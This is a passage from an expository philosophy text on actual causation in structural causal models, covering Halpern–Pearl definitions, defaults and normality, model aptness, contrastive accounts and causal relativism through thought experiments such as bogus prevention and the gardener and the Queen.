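The third, Asymmetry, comes from Carolina Sartorio and expresses the idea that a cause makes a difference. We can't keep all three principles, as the switch example with a variable for each track shows. The arrival depends on the train being on the right-hand track, which depends on the flip, so Dependence and Transitivity make the flip a cause of the arrival. If the engineer had not flipped the switch, the same reasoning about the left-hand track would have made not flipping it a cause of the arrival, which Asymmetry rules out if the flip is a cause.

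Beckers and Vennekens keep Dependence and Asymmetry and give up Transitivity only where it conflicts with Asymmetry. They hold that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e as long as the absence of c would not have contributed to e. In their sense, an event contributes to an effect if it is a NESS cause of it.

The condition also works when not every link in the chain is a dependence. Suppose that an accomplice presses a second detonator at the same moment as the bitten terrorist. The explosion no longer depends on the terrorist pressing with his left hand, although that press is still an overdetermining cause. The bite is still not a cause of the explosion, and the condition does not imply that it is, because without the bite the terrorist would have pressed with his right hand, which would also have contributed.

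The condition also counts against the updated HP definition. Suppose that one assassin puts cyanide in a victim's coffee and another adds a liquid that reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. Either poison is enough to kill. The updated definition counts the liquid as a cause of the death, because without the cyanide the death would depend on the liquid. Now suppose that the liquid forms arsenic by reacting with the cyanide instead. The liquid still causes the arsenic, and the arsenic is still a cause of the death. But the definition no longer counts the liquid as a cause of the death, because without the cyanide there would be no arsenic either.

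Beckers and Vennekens think nothing justifies the change. One could reply that in the second story the liquid is harmless without a poison that would have killed the victim anyway. Still, it is awkward to say that the arsenic killed the victim but the liquid that produced the arsenic did not.

Their own definition gives the intuitive answer in all seven models in the table, because in each one either the candidate cause contributes nothing or its absence would have contributed too. Adding the point one metre from the hiker's head to the model does not change the answer, because if the boulder had not fallen, its absence from that point would have contributed to his survival.

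A drawback of Beckers and Vennekens's definition is that it doesn't count Trainee's shot as a cause in Backup. They reply that the usual model leaves out the chance that Supervisor would have missed or lost her nerve. Once we include it, the absence of Trainee's shot might not have contributed to the death, so the shot can count as a cause. If a story stipulates that Supervisor could not have failed, they accept that Trainee's shot did not cause the death. They compare the shot to flipping a railway switch when Victim is tied to the line beyond the point where the tracks rejoin. But a shot that kills someone still seems different from a choice between two tracks, however reliable the backup.

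## Why do cases with the same equations get different verdicts?

An assassin plans to poison Victim's coffee but decides not to. Bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. Victim drinks the coffee and lives. Philosophers call this story bogus prevention, and Hitchcock took it from Eric Hiddleston. Victim was never in danger, so it would be odd to say that the antidote saved Victim's life.

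Let N be 1 if nobody poisons the coffee, A be 1 if Bodyguard adds the antidote, and L be 1 if Victim lives. N and A are both 1, and:

- L = N or A

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks (ST = 1 and BT = 1), and the rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle shatters if either of them throws (BS = ST or BT). This model is identical to the antidote model except for the names of the variables. Yet most people call each throw a cause of the shattering and deny that the antidote was a cause of Victim's survival.

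The HP definitions treat the two cases alike:

- Updated HP: Set N to 0, so that the coffee is poisoned. Victim then lives with the antidote and dies without it. Victim also lives if we add the antidote and leave N alone. The antidote is therefore a cause, as is each throw.
- Modified HP: Removing the antidote alone makes no difference, and neither does poisoning the coffee alone. Doing both kills Victim. The antidote is therefore part of a cause, as is each throw.

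Hitchcock's original test for active routes also treats the two cases alike, but counts neither the antidote nor the throws as causes. Any definition that uses only equations and actual values has to give the same verdict on both, so it can't agree with most people about both. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

Someone who doubts that overdetermining events are causes could accept the verdicts of the original test. But a second pair of cases is a problem for that test too. Assistant, a bodyguard hoping for promotion, wants to look as if he has foiled a poisoning. He puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and his friend Buddy then adds the poison. Buddy would not have added it without the antidote. So A = 1, N = not A, and L = N or A.

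These are the equations for Backup, with the antidote in place of Trainee's shot. If we hold N at its actual value of 0 and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so the original test and all three HP definitions count the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. Many people would deny this, because the antidote brought about the only threat it countered. Hitchcock reports that others disagree or have no clear view, so this case is weaker evidence than bogus prevention.

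### Default values and self-contained networks

Several philosophers have responded by adding information about what is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law.

Hitchcock proposed in 2007 that each variable has a default value, the one we would expect if we knew of no cause that had intervened. Other values are deviant. For human actions, the default is usually whatever requires no voluntary movement. But defaults are not always absences. A working digestive system is a default, and so is being alive, at least for someone who was alive this morning. (In a model of the raising of Lazarus, the default would be that he stays dead.)

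The two cases differ in their variables' default values, which the equations leave out. In the rocks case, all three variables default to 0. In the coffee case, A defaults to 0, but N and L default to 1, because coffee normally contains no poison and people normally survive drinking it.

Hitchcock's rule applies to the network that connects a candidate cause X to an effect Y, which consists of X, Y and every variable on a route between them. The network is self-contained if each variable in it that has parents in the network takes a default value whenever all of those parents do. Parents outside the network keep their actual values. In a self-contained network, X = x is a cause of Y = y if and only if Y depends on X in the but-for sense. The rule gives four possible results:

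| | Self-contained network | Network that is not self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on the candidate | cause | "parasitic dependence", which may or may not be causation |
| The effect does not depend on the candidate | not a cause | another definition has to decide |

In the unneeded antidote case, the network contains only A and L. Without the antidote, Victim still lives, which is the default, so the network is self-contained. Victim's survival doesn't depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. In the case of Suzy's throw, the network contains ST and BS. Without her throw, Billy's rock still shatters the bottle, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained. We can therefore use the updated HP definition or Hitchcock's weaker test, and her throw is a cause.

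The rule also distinguishes Assistant's antidote from Trainee's shot. Without the antidote, there is no poison and Victim lives, so every value is a default. But if Trainee doesn't shoot, Supervisor does, which is deviant.

Hitchcock uses defaults to handle late preemption without a variable for anything like Billy's miss. Suppose two people poison Victim at noon, one with a poison that kills within an hour and the other with a poison that takes between one and two hours. The default for Victim's state at two o'clock is whatever it was at one o'clock. Victim is dead at one, so being dead at two is a default. The network from the slow poison to Victim's state at two is therefore self-contained, and the slow poison is not a cause because Victim's state at two does not depend on it. The network from the fast poison is not self-contained, because without that poison Victim would have been alive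 at one and dead at two. The weaker test then counts the fast poison as a cause.

But the rule gives a questionable verdict when there are two preventers. Suppose the coffee really is poisoned and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise it. If either had held back, Victim would still have lived. Each network is self-contained, so the rule counts neither antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. Hitchcock replies that people are less sure about this case than about two poisoners, and that the antidote added first neutralises the poison. A model with variables for the state of the coffee after each step gives that result, but this doesn't help if both antidotes go in together.

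### Replacing actual values with normal ones

In Hall's 2007 account, an event is a cause if the effect depends on it in some reduction. A reduction is a simpler situation that obeys the same equations. The cause and the effect keep their actual values in it, and every other variable has either its actual value or its default value.

For Suzy's throw, we can set Billy's throw to its default of 0, and the shattering then depends on hers. For the unneeded antidote, N is 1 both actually and by default, so no reduction contains any poison, and the antidote never makes a difference. Hall's test also separates Suzy from Billy when her rock hits first. If we set her throw to 0 to show that his was a cause, his rock hits the bottle. That hit is neither what actually happened nor the default, so the result is not a reduction.

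The philosopher Peter Menzies gives normality a larger role, letting it help determine which counterfactuals are true. In its simplest form, his test sets the background to its most normal values and follows the equations from there. An event is a cause if the effect then occurs with it and not without it. From a normal start, Victim lives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause of Victim's survival. Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking, because normally nobody else is throwing rocks at it.

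This simple form discards too much of what happened. If the coffee was poisoned and a single antidote saved Victim, the test starts from unpoisoned coffee, so the antidote makes no difference. The test also counts Billy's throw as a cause even when Suzy's rock hit first, because his throw would have shattered the bottle if everything else had started out normal. One could treat the poison as part of the normal background in the first case, but that amounts to restoring an actual value.

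### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the HP definition but restrict its witnesses. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, a world is any assignment of values to the variables, even one that violates the equations. A normality ordering, written ⪰, compares worlds by how normal they are. It is reflexive and transitive, but two worlds can be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other.

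Let s be the actual world, and let s′ be the world that results from setting X to x′ and W to w′. The revised definition adds one requirement to AC2(a):

- s′ ⪰ s. The witness must be at least as normal as the actual world.

As a guideline, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none takes a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are usually incomparable. When a variable depends on others, its value usually counts as typical if it satisfies the variable's equation.

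The witness for the unneeded antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. That world is more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote but less typical in containing poison, so the two are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. The witness for Suzy's throw is a world where nobody throws. That world is more normal than the actual one, where both throw, so her throw is a cause. If we add the same requirement to the modified definition, the antidote is no longer part of a cause, but each throw still is.

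Whether worlds can be incomparable affects the verdict here. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) had instead used numerical ranks, with 0 for a world with neither poison nor antidote, 1 for a world with one of them and 2 for a world with both. A witness could have any rank up to that of the actual world. They conclude that the antidote is not a cause, but on this ranking it still is, because the actual world, with only the antidote, and the witness, with only the poison, both have rank 1.

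Assistant's antidote is harder to rule out as a cause. The witness is a world where Buddy adds poison although there is no antidote. If adding poison and adding antidote are both atypical, this world is more normal than the actual one, which contains both, and the antidote remains a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank the ways in which Buddy's behaviour could depend on Assistant's. It is most typical for Buddy never to add poison, less typical to add it only after the antidote, and least typical to add it regardless. The witness fits only the last pattern, so it is no longer more normal than the actual world. The ranking is a reasonable description of Buddy's possible motives, but it's hard to believe that anyone would have chosen it without knowing which verdict they wanted.

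| Candidate cause and effect | Self-contained networks | Reductions | Simplest test from normal values | Updated HP with ranked worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two rocks that hit together; the shattering | cause, by another definition | cause | cause | cause |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee; survival | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Trainee's shot, with a variable for Supervisor's readiness; the death | cause, by another definition | cause | cause | cause |
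| Assistant's antidote; survival | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause, with the special ranking |
| A single antidote in poisoned coffee; survival | parasitic dependence | cause | not a cause | cause |
| One of two antidotes in poisoned coffee; survival | not a cause | cause | not a cause | cause |

Defaults change how a test uses actual values. The modified HP definition lets us hold a variable fixed only at its actual value. Hall also allows its default value, and the simplest test from normal values starts from the default even when the variable actually had a different value. The normality ranking keeps the HP rules for holding variables fixed, but prevents a test from relying on a world that is less normal than ours or can't be compared with ours.

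Under this last restriction, something can pass the but-for test and still not be a cause. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so both pass the test. But the witness for the oxygen is a world without any, which is less normal than the actual world, so the oxygen is not a cause. If the fire were in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would be a cause.

### The gardener and the Queen

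A gardener fails to water some plants in hot weather, and they die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but few people would say that she caused their death. Let G and Q be 1 if the gardener and the Queen water the plants, and D be 1 if the plants die:

- D = not G and not Q

G and Q are both 0, so D = 1. The death depends on each omission in the same way, and both are causes under all three HP definitions.

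In the ranking, we can treat watering as typical for the gardener, whose job it is, and not watering as typical for the Queen. The gardener's omission is then a cause, because a world where the gardener waters the plants is more normal than the actual world, but the Queen's omission is not, because a world where she waters them is less normal. The test from normal values gives the same verdicts, since the Queen's omission makes no difference if the gardener waters the plants as usual.

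Hitchcock's self-contained networks do not distinguish the gardener from the Queen, because the default for both is to do nothing. Each omission is a case of parasitic dependence, since the plants depended on the gardener and the Queen only because the heat was already killing them.

Halpern and Hitchcock also work through a hospital with 100 doctors. Doctor 1 has the job of treating Billy but forgets, and he is still ill the next day. Any of the others could have treated him. They rank the worlds as follows:

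- Rank 0: nobody has the job and nobody treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor has the job and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor has the job and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor has the job and a different doctor treats him.

The actual world has rank 2. The world where Doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so Doctor 1's omission is a cause of Billy's illness. A world where one of the other 99 doctors treats him has rank 3, so their omissions are not causes.

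Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes even when they agree about the equations. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes, Lewis and Schaffer accept that they are, and Phil Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks whether an omission is a cause depends on what the person was supposed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent each view by a different ranking of what is normal. If doing nothing is always more normal than acting, no omission is a cause. That ranking needs a clear line between acting and not acting, though, and Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is acting or not.

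### Better and worse causes

The ranking can also be used to compare causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and a witness is best if no other witness for that cause is more normal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* grades causes by their best witnesses and predicts that the more normal a cause's best witness is, the more willing people will be to call it a cause.

This lets causation weaken along a chain. In an example based on an Irish court case, a lit match on a ship sets fire to some rum, the fire destroys the ship, the insurer Lloyd's loses a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. For the suicide to depend on the match, there must be rum and other flammable material nearby, the ship must be insured with Lloyd's, and the executive must be mentally unstable. For it to depend on the financial loss, only the executive's instability is needed. The witness for the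 loss contains fewer unusual conditions, so the loss is a better cause than the match. The more unusual the conditions needed for the effect, the weaker the cause, so a long chain of ordinary steps need not weaken it much.

The grades also depend on what other people did. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted out of malice. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as more typical than negligence, and negligence as more typical than malice. Anne's negligence is therefore a better cause than Bob's carelessness but a worse one than his malice. This ranking shifts in the same direction as the law, but it still counts Anne as a cause when Bob is malicious, and the law does not.

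### The case against defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer reject these additions in *Cause without Default* (2017). They think at least one model in a problematic pair is inapt, often because it leaves out too much, so the two cases don't really have the same structure.

This works well for bogus prevention. Let R be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison:

- R = A and not N
- L = N or R

These are the equations for the rock throwers when Suzy's rock hits first, with the absence of poison in place of her hit, the antidote in place of Billy's throw, and R in place of Billy's hit. On the updated definition, the antidote is not a cause, because if we poison the coffee but restore R to its actual value of 0, Victim dies despite the antidote. On the modified definition, the absence of poison is a cause by itself, and the antidote is not even part of one. Two rocks that hit together remain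 joint or separate causes, depending on the definition, however many variables we add for their flight. Halpern and Hitchcock give the model with R in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable" to their own solution.

A modeller could have added a variable that favours the antidote instead, representing the case where only the absence of poison keeps Victim alive. But R stands for a chemical reaction that either happens or doesn't, and this alternative variable doesn't seem to stand for any process.

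The same addition doesn't help with Assistant's antidote, which does neutralise poison. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, there is no reaction and Victim dies. Blanchard and Schaffer would need another reason to call this model inapt, for example that Buddy is too unlikely to add poison without the antidote. That comes close to reintroducing normality.

For the gardener and the Queen, they can say that both omissions are causes and that norms bias our judgement. We can more easily imagine abnormal events having gone differently, and this affects what we call a cause but is not part of what causation is. Lewis took a similar view of our habit of singling out one cause among many, which he called "invidious discrimination".

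They also object that defaults are nearly a free parameter, so a theorist can choose them to get the desired result. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world above every witness, but they reply that people can give reasons for or against a ranking, as lawyers do. For example, if a seat belt met the legal standard but broke in an extreme crash, a court would blame the crash, not the belt.

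The reasons for calling an event normal can conflict. Jonathan Livengood asked about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering them is normal in that the neighbour ought to do it, but abnormal in that nobody expects it. Halpern and Hitchcock guess that people would attribute the flowers' death less to this neighbour than to a reliable one, and partly to the owner for choosing someone so unreliable.

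Their main defence is that Blanchard and Schaffer are wrong to expect claims about actual causes to be objective. The equations are objective, and they give us what we need for prediction. Claims about actual causes serve mainly to assign responsibility after the event or, as Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue, to pick out what we should change next time. A concept with either purpose ought to distinguish the gardener from the Queen. Experiments find that norms affect what people call a cause, but both sides expect this.

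The case for defaults is stronger when people accept the same model and still disagree. Adding a variable for whether the poison was neutralised can change our view of the antidote, but it is hard to think of a variable that would settle whether the Queen's omission helped to kill the plants. Halpern and Hitchcock can say that the two sides rank the possibilities differently and neither has the facts wrong, whereas Blanchard and Schaffer have to say that one side is mistaken.

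## Which variables and values belong in the model?

Blanchard and Schaffer handle the unneeded antidote by adding a variable for whether it neutralised any poison. The rock-throwing example needs extra variables too. Suppose its only variables are whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), with BS = ST or BT. Swapping Suzy and Billy leaves this model unchanged, so any definition that counts her throw as a cause must also count his, even though her rock arrived first. Once we add variables for whether each rock hits (SH and BH), most of the definitions count only Suzy's throw as a cause.

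Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from this that we need a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause if we are to argue that one event preempted another. Lawyers already argue this way. If two people fired and a single bullet killed the victim, a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left, where one of the shooters was standing.

This seems to require the modeller to know the answer before choosing the variables. McDonald raises a similar worry about the whole literature. Philosophers mostly test their definitions on models that seem natural, but those models may seem natural only because they capture the causal structure we already recognise.

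Halpern and Hitchcock reply that although the modeller chooses the variables, the world then determines which equations are correct. For example, if both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, we can still add SH and BH, but the correct equation is now BH = BT, and the two throws remain exactly alike. In the original story, the asymmetry in Suzy's favour comes from the equation BH = BT and not SH, which anyone could check by throwing rocks, without a view about what caused what. So we can add the extra variables without assuming that Suzy's throw was the cause. But this doesn't tell a modeller which variables to add, or when to stop.

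### Conditions on an apt model

Everyone agrees that an apt model must at least be accurate: its exogenous variables must have their actual values, and the counterfactuals it implies must be true. Hitchcock rejected the model of Dog Bite with a variable for each hand because it fails this condition. But which counterfactuals are true depends on what counts as an intervention. If interventions are defined in causal terms, as Woodward defines them, then the accuracy condition is causal too.

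Different variables must also stand for distinct events. Otherwise, as Halpern and Hitchcock point out, we could intervene to make someone say "Hello" loudly without saying "Hello", which is impossible. Conversely, the values of a single variable must exclude one another. Suppose we replaced SH and BH with a variable H that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The model could not represent the case where neither rock hits, and the shattering would not depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency.

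But it can be unclear whether two events are distinct. In the railway example, one train can't be on both tracks at once, so "on the left-hand track" and "on the right-hand track" look like two values of one variable. McDonald points out that there could have been a second train. Both tracks could then have been occupied, so each needs its own variable. Whether the engineer's flip caused the train's arrival therefore depends on how many trains there could have been.

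The values of a variable must cover all the alternatives, which can also limit the questions we can ask. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine that Jones dies just before his eightieth birthday, and that a variable records whether he dies then or lives on. Neither value applies if he was never born, so a model with this variable can't count his birth as a cause of his death.

Many philosophers add that the alternatives must be serious possibilities, which would exclude the Queen's watering the gardener's plants. No one has said precisely what makes a possibility serious. If the answer depends on our interests, so does actual causation. McDonald notes that one could accept this and still hold that the equations describe a causal structure that does not depend on us.

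Some variables satisfy all these conditions and are still absurd. For example, one variable could represent whether you are such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC, and another whether Plato grieves. All the definitions would then imply that your being such that Socrates died caused Plato's grief. We could require variables to stand for intrinsic properties, which concern only the thing that has them, but this would also exclude Xanthippe's becoming a widow, which might well have made her sad. A looser ban on unnatural properties fits our judgements better, but it again raises the question Yablo left open of what makes one fact more natural than another.

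None of this prevents a model from having too few variables. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, proposes a condition for philosophers who don't want to add norms to solve the problem of cases with matching equations. The condition is that an apt model must include any variable that would partially mediate between variables it already contains. W partially mediates between X and Z if X influences W, W influences Z, and X still appears in the equation for Z.

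We could add a variable BH, for whether Billy's rock hits, to the three-variable model of the rocks, with BH = BT and not ST, and BS = ST or BH. Suzy's throw then influences the shattering both directly and through BH, so BH is a partial mediator and we must include it. If the rocks hit together, Billy's hit doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, so we can keep the smaller model. The condition also requires the variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. But it would equally require the rival variable for whether only the absence of poison kept Victim alive, because that variable partially mediates between the antidote and survival. To exclude it, we again need a rule about which variables stand for something real.

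### Verdicts that keep changing

In 2010, Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether a verdict could keep alternating between "cause" and "not a cause" as a modeller added more variables. If it could, a lawyer would have good reason to object to an opponent's model when a larger one gave the opposite verdict. If the verdict eventually stopped changing, that would be a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled.

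The antidote in unpoisoned coffee shows how the verdict can alternate. As before, A = 1 means that Bodyguard adds the antidote, N = 1 that nobody poisons the coffee, and L = 1 that Victim lives. Suppose there might also have been a second assassin with a different poison, which the same antidote neutralises, and let N2 = 1 mean that this assassin adds nothing. R and R2 record whether the antidote neutralises each poison. In the table, each row keeps the variables from the row above:

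| Variable added | Equation for survival | Is the antidote a cause on the updated HP definition? |
|---|---|---|
| none (only A and L) | L = 1 | no |
| N | L = N or A | yes |
| R = A and not N | L = N or R | no |
| N2 | L = (N or R) and (N2 or A) | yes |
| R2 = A and not N2 | L = (N or R) and (N2 or R2) | no |

Each new threat lets us suppose a poisoning in which the antidote would have mattered, but adding a variable that records neutralisation, and restoring it to its actual value of 0, removes that possibility. Every model in the table is accurate, and we could keep adding assassins forever. On the modified definition, the antidote likewise alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one.

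Halpern later proved that adding variables can make the verdict alternate without end between "cause" and "not a cause". He also proved that, under suitable assumptions about what is normal, an added variable can change "cause" to "not a cause", but no further variable can change it back. Taking normality into account would make the answer "no" in every row of the table, because each "yes" relies on a world with poison in the coffee, which is not at least as normal as the actual one. McDonald reports that Halpern treats stability as a consequence of adding norms. Anyone who rejects norms has reason to worry, because without them the verdicts can still alternate.

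One way to avoid the worry is to say that c caused e if c counts as a cause of e in at least one apt model. Two apt models can then give different verdicts without conflict, because one positive verdict is enough. But the account of aptness must then exclude the models in the second and fourth rows, since either would make the antidote a cause. Hall instead requires c to count as a cause in every apt model, and so has to exclude models in which a real cause fails the test, as the first arsonist's match does when the test holds only actual values fixed. McDonald concludes that the choice between "some" and "every" matters less than it seems, because it mainly changes which models the account of aptness must exclude.

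### Adding a value

The number of values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door sticks and opens only if he gives it a solid push. If the model covers only the door, the variable for his push needs two values, one for a solid push and one for anything less. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs three values, for no push, a normal push and a solid push.

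Adding a value to a variable can also turn a non-cause into a cause. In Dog Bite, the terrorist presses the button whether or not the dog bites his right hand, so the bite did not cause the explosion. Now let D have a third value, 2, for a mauling so severe that he can't press the button. If we change D from 1 to 2, then P = 0 and the bomb doesn't explode. The explosion now depends on D, and since the definitions let us change a candidate cause to any of its other values, the bite counts as a cause, even though what actually happened is the same. The requirement to cover every alternative favours including the mauling, but the requirement to stick to serious possibilities may favour leaving it out.

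Cei Maslen and Schaffer have defended contrastive accounts of causation, in which a causal claim includes the alternatives to both the cause and the effect. The claim has the form "c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*", so causation relates four things. On this view, the bite caused an explosion rather than none if the alternative is a mauling, but not if the alternative is no bite. We can adapt the HP definitions to such claims by changing AC2(a), the but-for test under a contingency. The contrastive version replaces c with c\* specifically and requires that e\* would then occur.

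This removes the disagreement about the bite, because the two verdicts now answer different questions. It doesn't tell us how to answer someone who simply asks whether the bite caused the explosion. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow (2022) counts c as a cause of e if some pair of contrasts makes the causal claim true, so the bite is a cause whenever the mauling is in the model. Without that rule, we have to get the contrast from the conversation.

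Contrasts are more helpful with Bennett's rain, which delayed a fire without seeming to cause it. In the version Halpern and Pearl discuss, it rains heavily in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and the forest catches fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. The variable F is 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. F is 1 if there is a storm in May and no rain in April. F is 2 if there is a storm in June and the forest didn't burn in May.

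In fact, F = 2 (a fire in June). Without the rain, F would have been 1 (a fire in May), so the rain caused the June fire. But it didn't cause there to be a fire, because "F is 1 or 2" would have been true without it. No contingency changes this, since removing the rain can make a fire happen earlier but never prevent one. In contrastive terms, the rain caused a fire in June rather than in May, but not a fire rather than none.

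Lewis would have asked whether the June fire was the same event as the May fire that didn't happen. Halpern and Hitchcock think it is hard to make progress on such a question directly, but easier to show how a bad choice of variables misleads us. In their example, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and he will start a fire if he goes. If C records whether he goes and a single variable F records whether there is ever a fire, then C = not F and F = C, and these equations have no solution. Giving F three values, as in the April example, isn't enough here, because the model then implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. With a separate variable for each month, the model has no loop and only a fire in May affects his plans. We can model Bennett's fire the same way without changing the verdicts on the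 rain.

### Two officers and one order

The number of values matters again in Schaffer's trumping case, where a major and a sergeant both order an advance and the soldiers obey the major. If the variables M and S record only whether the major and the sergeant order an advance, then the soldiers advance if M or S is 1, which is the same model as for the two arsonists. Halpern and Hitchcock object that this model leaves out the major's authority, which shows only when the two orders conflict.

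The finer model from the discussion of strong causation adds a third value for an order to retreat. We can also add a variable E for the order the soldiers take from the sergeant. E equals S if the major is silent and 0 (no order) otherwise. The soldiers' action then depends only on M and E. Since the major spoke, the actual value of E is 0.

| Model | Active route | Updated HP | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|
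| Two values per order | neither is a cause | both are causes | each is part of a cause |
| Three values per order | only the major's order | both are causes | only the major's order |
| Three values, with E added | only the major's order | only the major's order | only the major's order |

In the second model, only the major's order passes the but-for test, because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had ordered it. Under the updated definition, the sergeant's order no longer counts as a cause once we add E, because even if the major had been silent, resetting E to its actual value, 0, leaves the soldiers with no order to follow.

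The second model separates the two orders only because the officers could have ordered a retreat. If we compare each order only with silence, then silencing either officer alone changes nothing, and silencing both stops the advance. The modified definition then again counts the two orders as equal parts of one cause, which is hard to accept if the soldiers acted on the major's word and ignored the sergeant's. The third model avoids this result, provided that E stands for something that happens, such as the soldiers' attending to the sergeant. If the story stipulates that nothing like that happens, E looks like a variable we added to get the right answer.

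### Tracing a process

A theory would depend less on these choices if its verdicts stayed the same when the model changed in harmless ways. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, set out to find such a theory, and published a version of it in 2021. The theory starts from production, understood as an unbroken chain of deviant values, and weakens this relation just enough that removing an inessential variable never changes a verdict. One kind of inessential variable has a single parent and a single child, with no arrow directly from the parent to the child.

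The 2022 theory keeps default and deviant values but replaces the rule. We choose a contrast for the candidate cause and trace the changes that would follow from switching to it. A change is deviant if the variable's actual value is less default than its contrast. The rules are:

1. Work outwards from the cause, and deal with a variable's parents before the variable itself.
2. To trace a change to a variable, switch all of its parents that are already in the process to their contrasts and leave its other parents at their actual values. The variable's value must then change.
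3. If the rules let us include a deviant change, we must include it. We may leave out a change that is not deviant.
4. If we do include a change that is not deviant, we must follow everything downstream of it until the effects come together again in a single variable.

An event c is a cause of e if we can trace such a process from c to e without any unnecessary starting points.

In Backup, switching Trainee's shot from 1 to 0 would switch Supervisor's from 0 to 1. Not shooting is a default, so this change is not deviant and we may leave it out. If Supervisor's shot stays at 0, switching Trainee's shot to 0 prevents the death, so Trainee's shot was a cause.

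Boulder shows the advantage of the rules, which give the same verdict whether or not the model includes B, the variable for the boulder being one metre from the hiker's head. With B, the equations are D = F, B = F and S = (not B) or D. Ducking is deviant, and so is a boulder just in front of someone's face, so we have to include both changes. Setting D and B to 0 gives S = (not 0) or 0 = 1. The hiker still survives, so the fall did not cause his survival. On Hitchcock's definition and the HP definitions, adding B made the fall a cause.

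Gallow has since given up the original aim, because of two games with the same equations. In the first, Fozzie and Harry each have a switch, and $1,000,000 burns if the switches end up misaligned, as they are to begin with. Fozzie flips his switch to save the money. Harry wants an explosion, so he flips his as well, and the money burns. Let F and H be 1 if Fozzie and Harry flip their switches:

- H = F
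- The money burns if F and H are equal.

In the second game, the money burns if exactly one of two bombs is active. Kermit flips a switch that activates the first bomb. If he hadn't, Miss Piggy would have activated the second. Kermit's flip seems to have caused the fire, while Fozzie's achieved nothing. But the variable for Miss Piggy's bomb has a single parent and a single child, and if we remove it, we get exactly the equations for Fozzie and Harry, with the same default values. A theory whose verdicts never change when we remove such a variable must therefore give the same verdict on Kermit's flip and Fozzie's.

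The 2021 theory counted Fozzie's flip as a cause, and so do the HP definitions. Holding Harry's switch at its actual position and undoing Fozzie's flip saves the money. The new rules require us to include Harry's flip in the test because it is deviant. Undoing both flips leaves the money burning, so Fozzie's flip no longer counts as a cause. In Kermit's case, we may leave Miss Piggy's inactive bomb out of the test, so his flip is a cause, but only if the model contains that bomb. Gallow's theory still guarantees that adding a variable between a single parent and a single child never removes a cause, though it may reveal new ones.

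The guarantee doesn't extend to variables with more than one child. In Gallow's version of the switch, Filipa moves it from right to left, so the current that lights a lamp flows through the left-hand wire instead of the right. Gallow's model starts with the position of the switch. Neither position is more default than the other, so under rule 4 we must follow both wires, and the position is not a cause of the light. Suppose the model instead starts with whether Filipa flips the switch. Doing nothing is her default, as it is Kermit's, so we may leave out the right-hand wire, and her flip is a cause. If we then insert the position between the flip and the wires, the flip is no longer a cause. The verdict still depends on whether the modeller describes an action or the resulting position.

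### Causes relative to what could have happened

The choice of variables and values keeps affecting the verdicts, so perhaps causation itself is relative to something that choice reflects. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues for this by showing that even a model's accuracy is relative. In McDonald's example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all either scarlet or cyan, and she sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. A model with one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether she pecks implies that if the chip were red, she would peck. That is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, since any red chip there is scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any colour.

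If a single apt model is enough for causation, the chip's being red caused the peck, but that cause seems too general. The same rule can also admit irrelevant causes. Suppose the Prince of Wales promises to water a plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:20, and the biscuits are available only then, twenty minutes' run away. Eating the biscuits and watering the plant now exclude each other, so they can be two values of one variable. On this rule, eating the biscuits then caused the plant's death.

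McDonald makes causation relative to a modal profile, which is a range of ways the situation could have gone. Eating the biscuits killed the plant relative to a profile that holds fixed the locks and the layout of the palace, but not relative to one in which the Prince could have done both. Everyday claims usually leave the profile unstated, and we prefer profiles that hold fixed only common facts, because claims based on those are useful in more situations. Once we choose a profile, what causes what is not up to us. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that anyone who analyses causation with causal models and takes it to be independent of our minds and language is committed to this view. McDonald also treats contrastive accounts as another kind of relativism.

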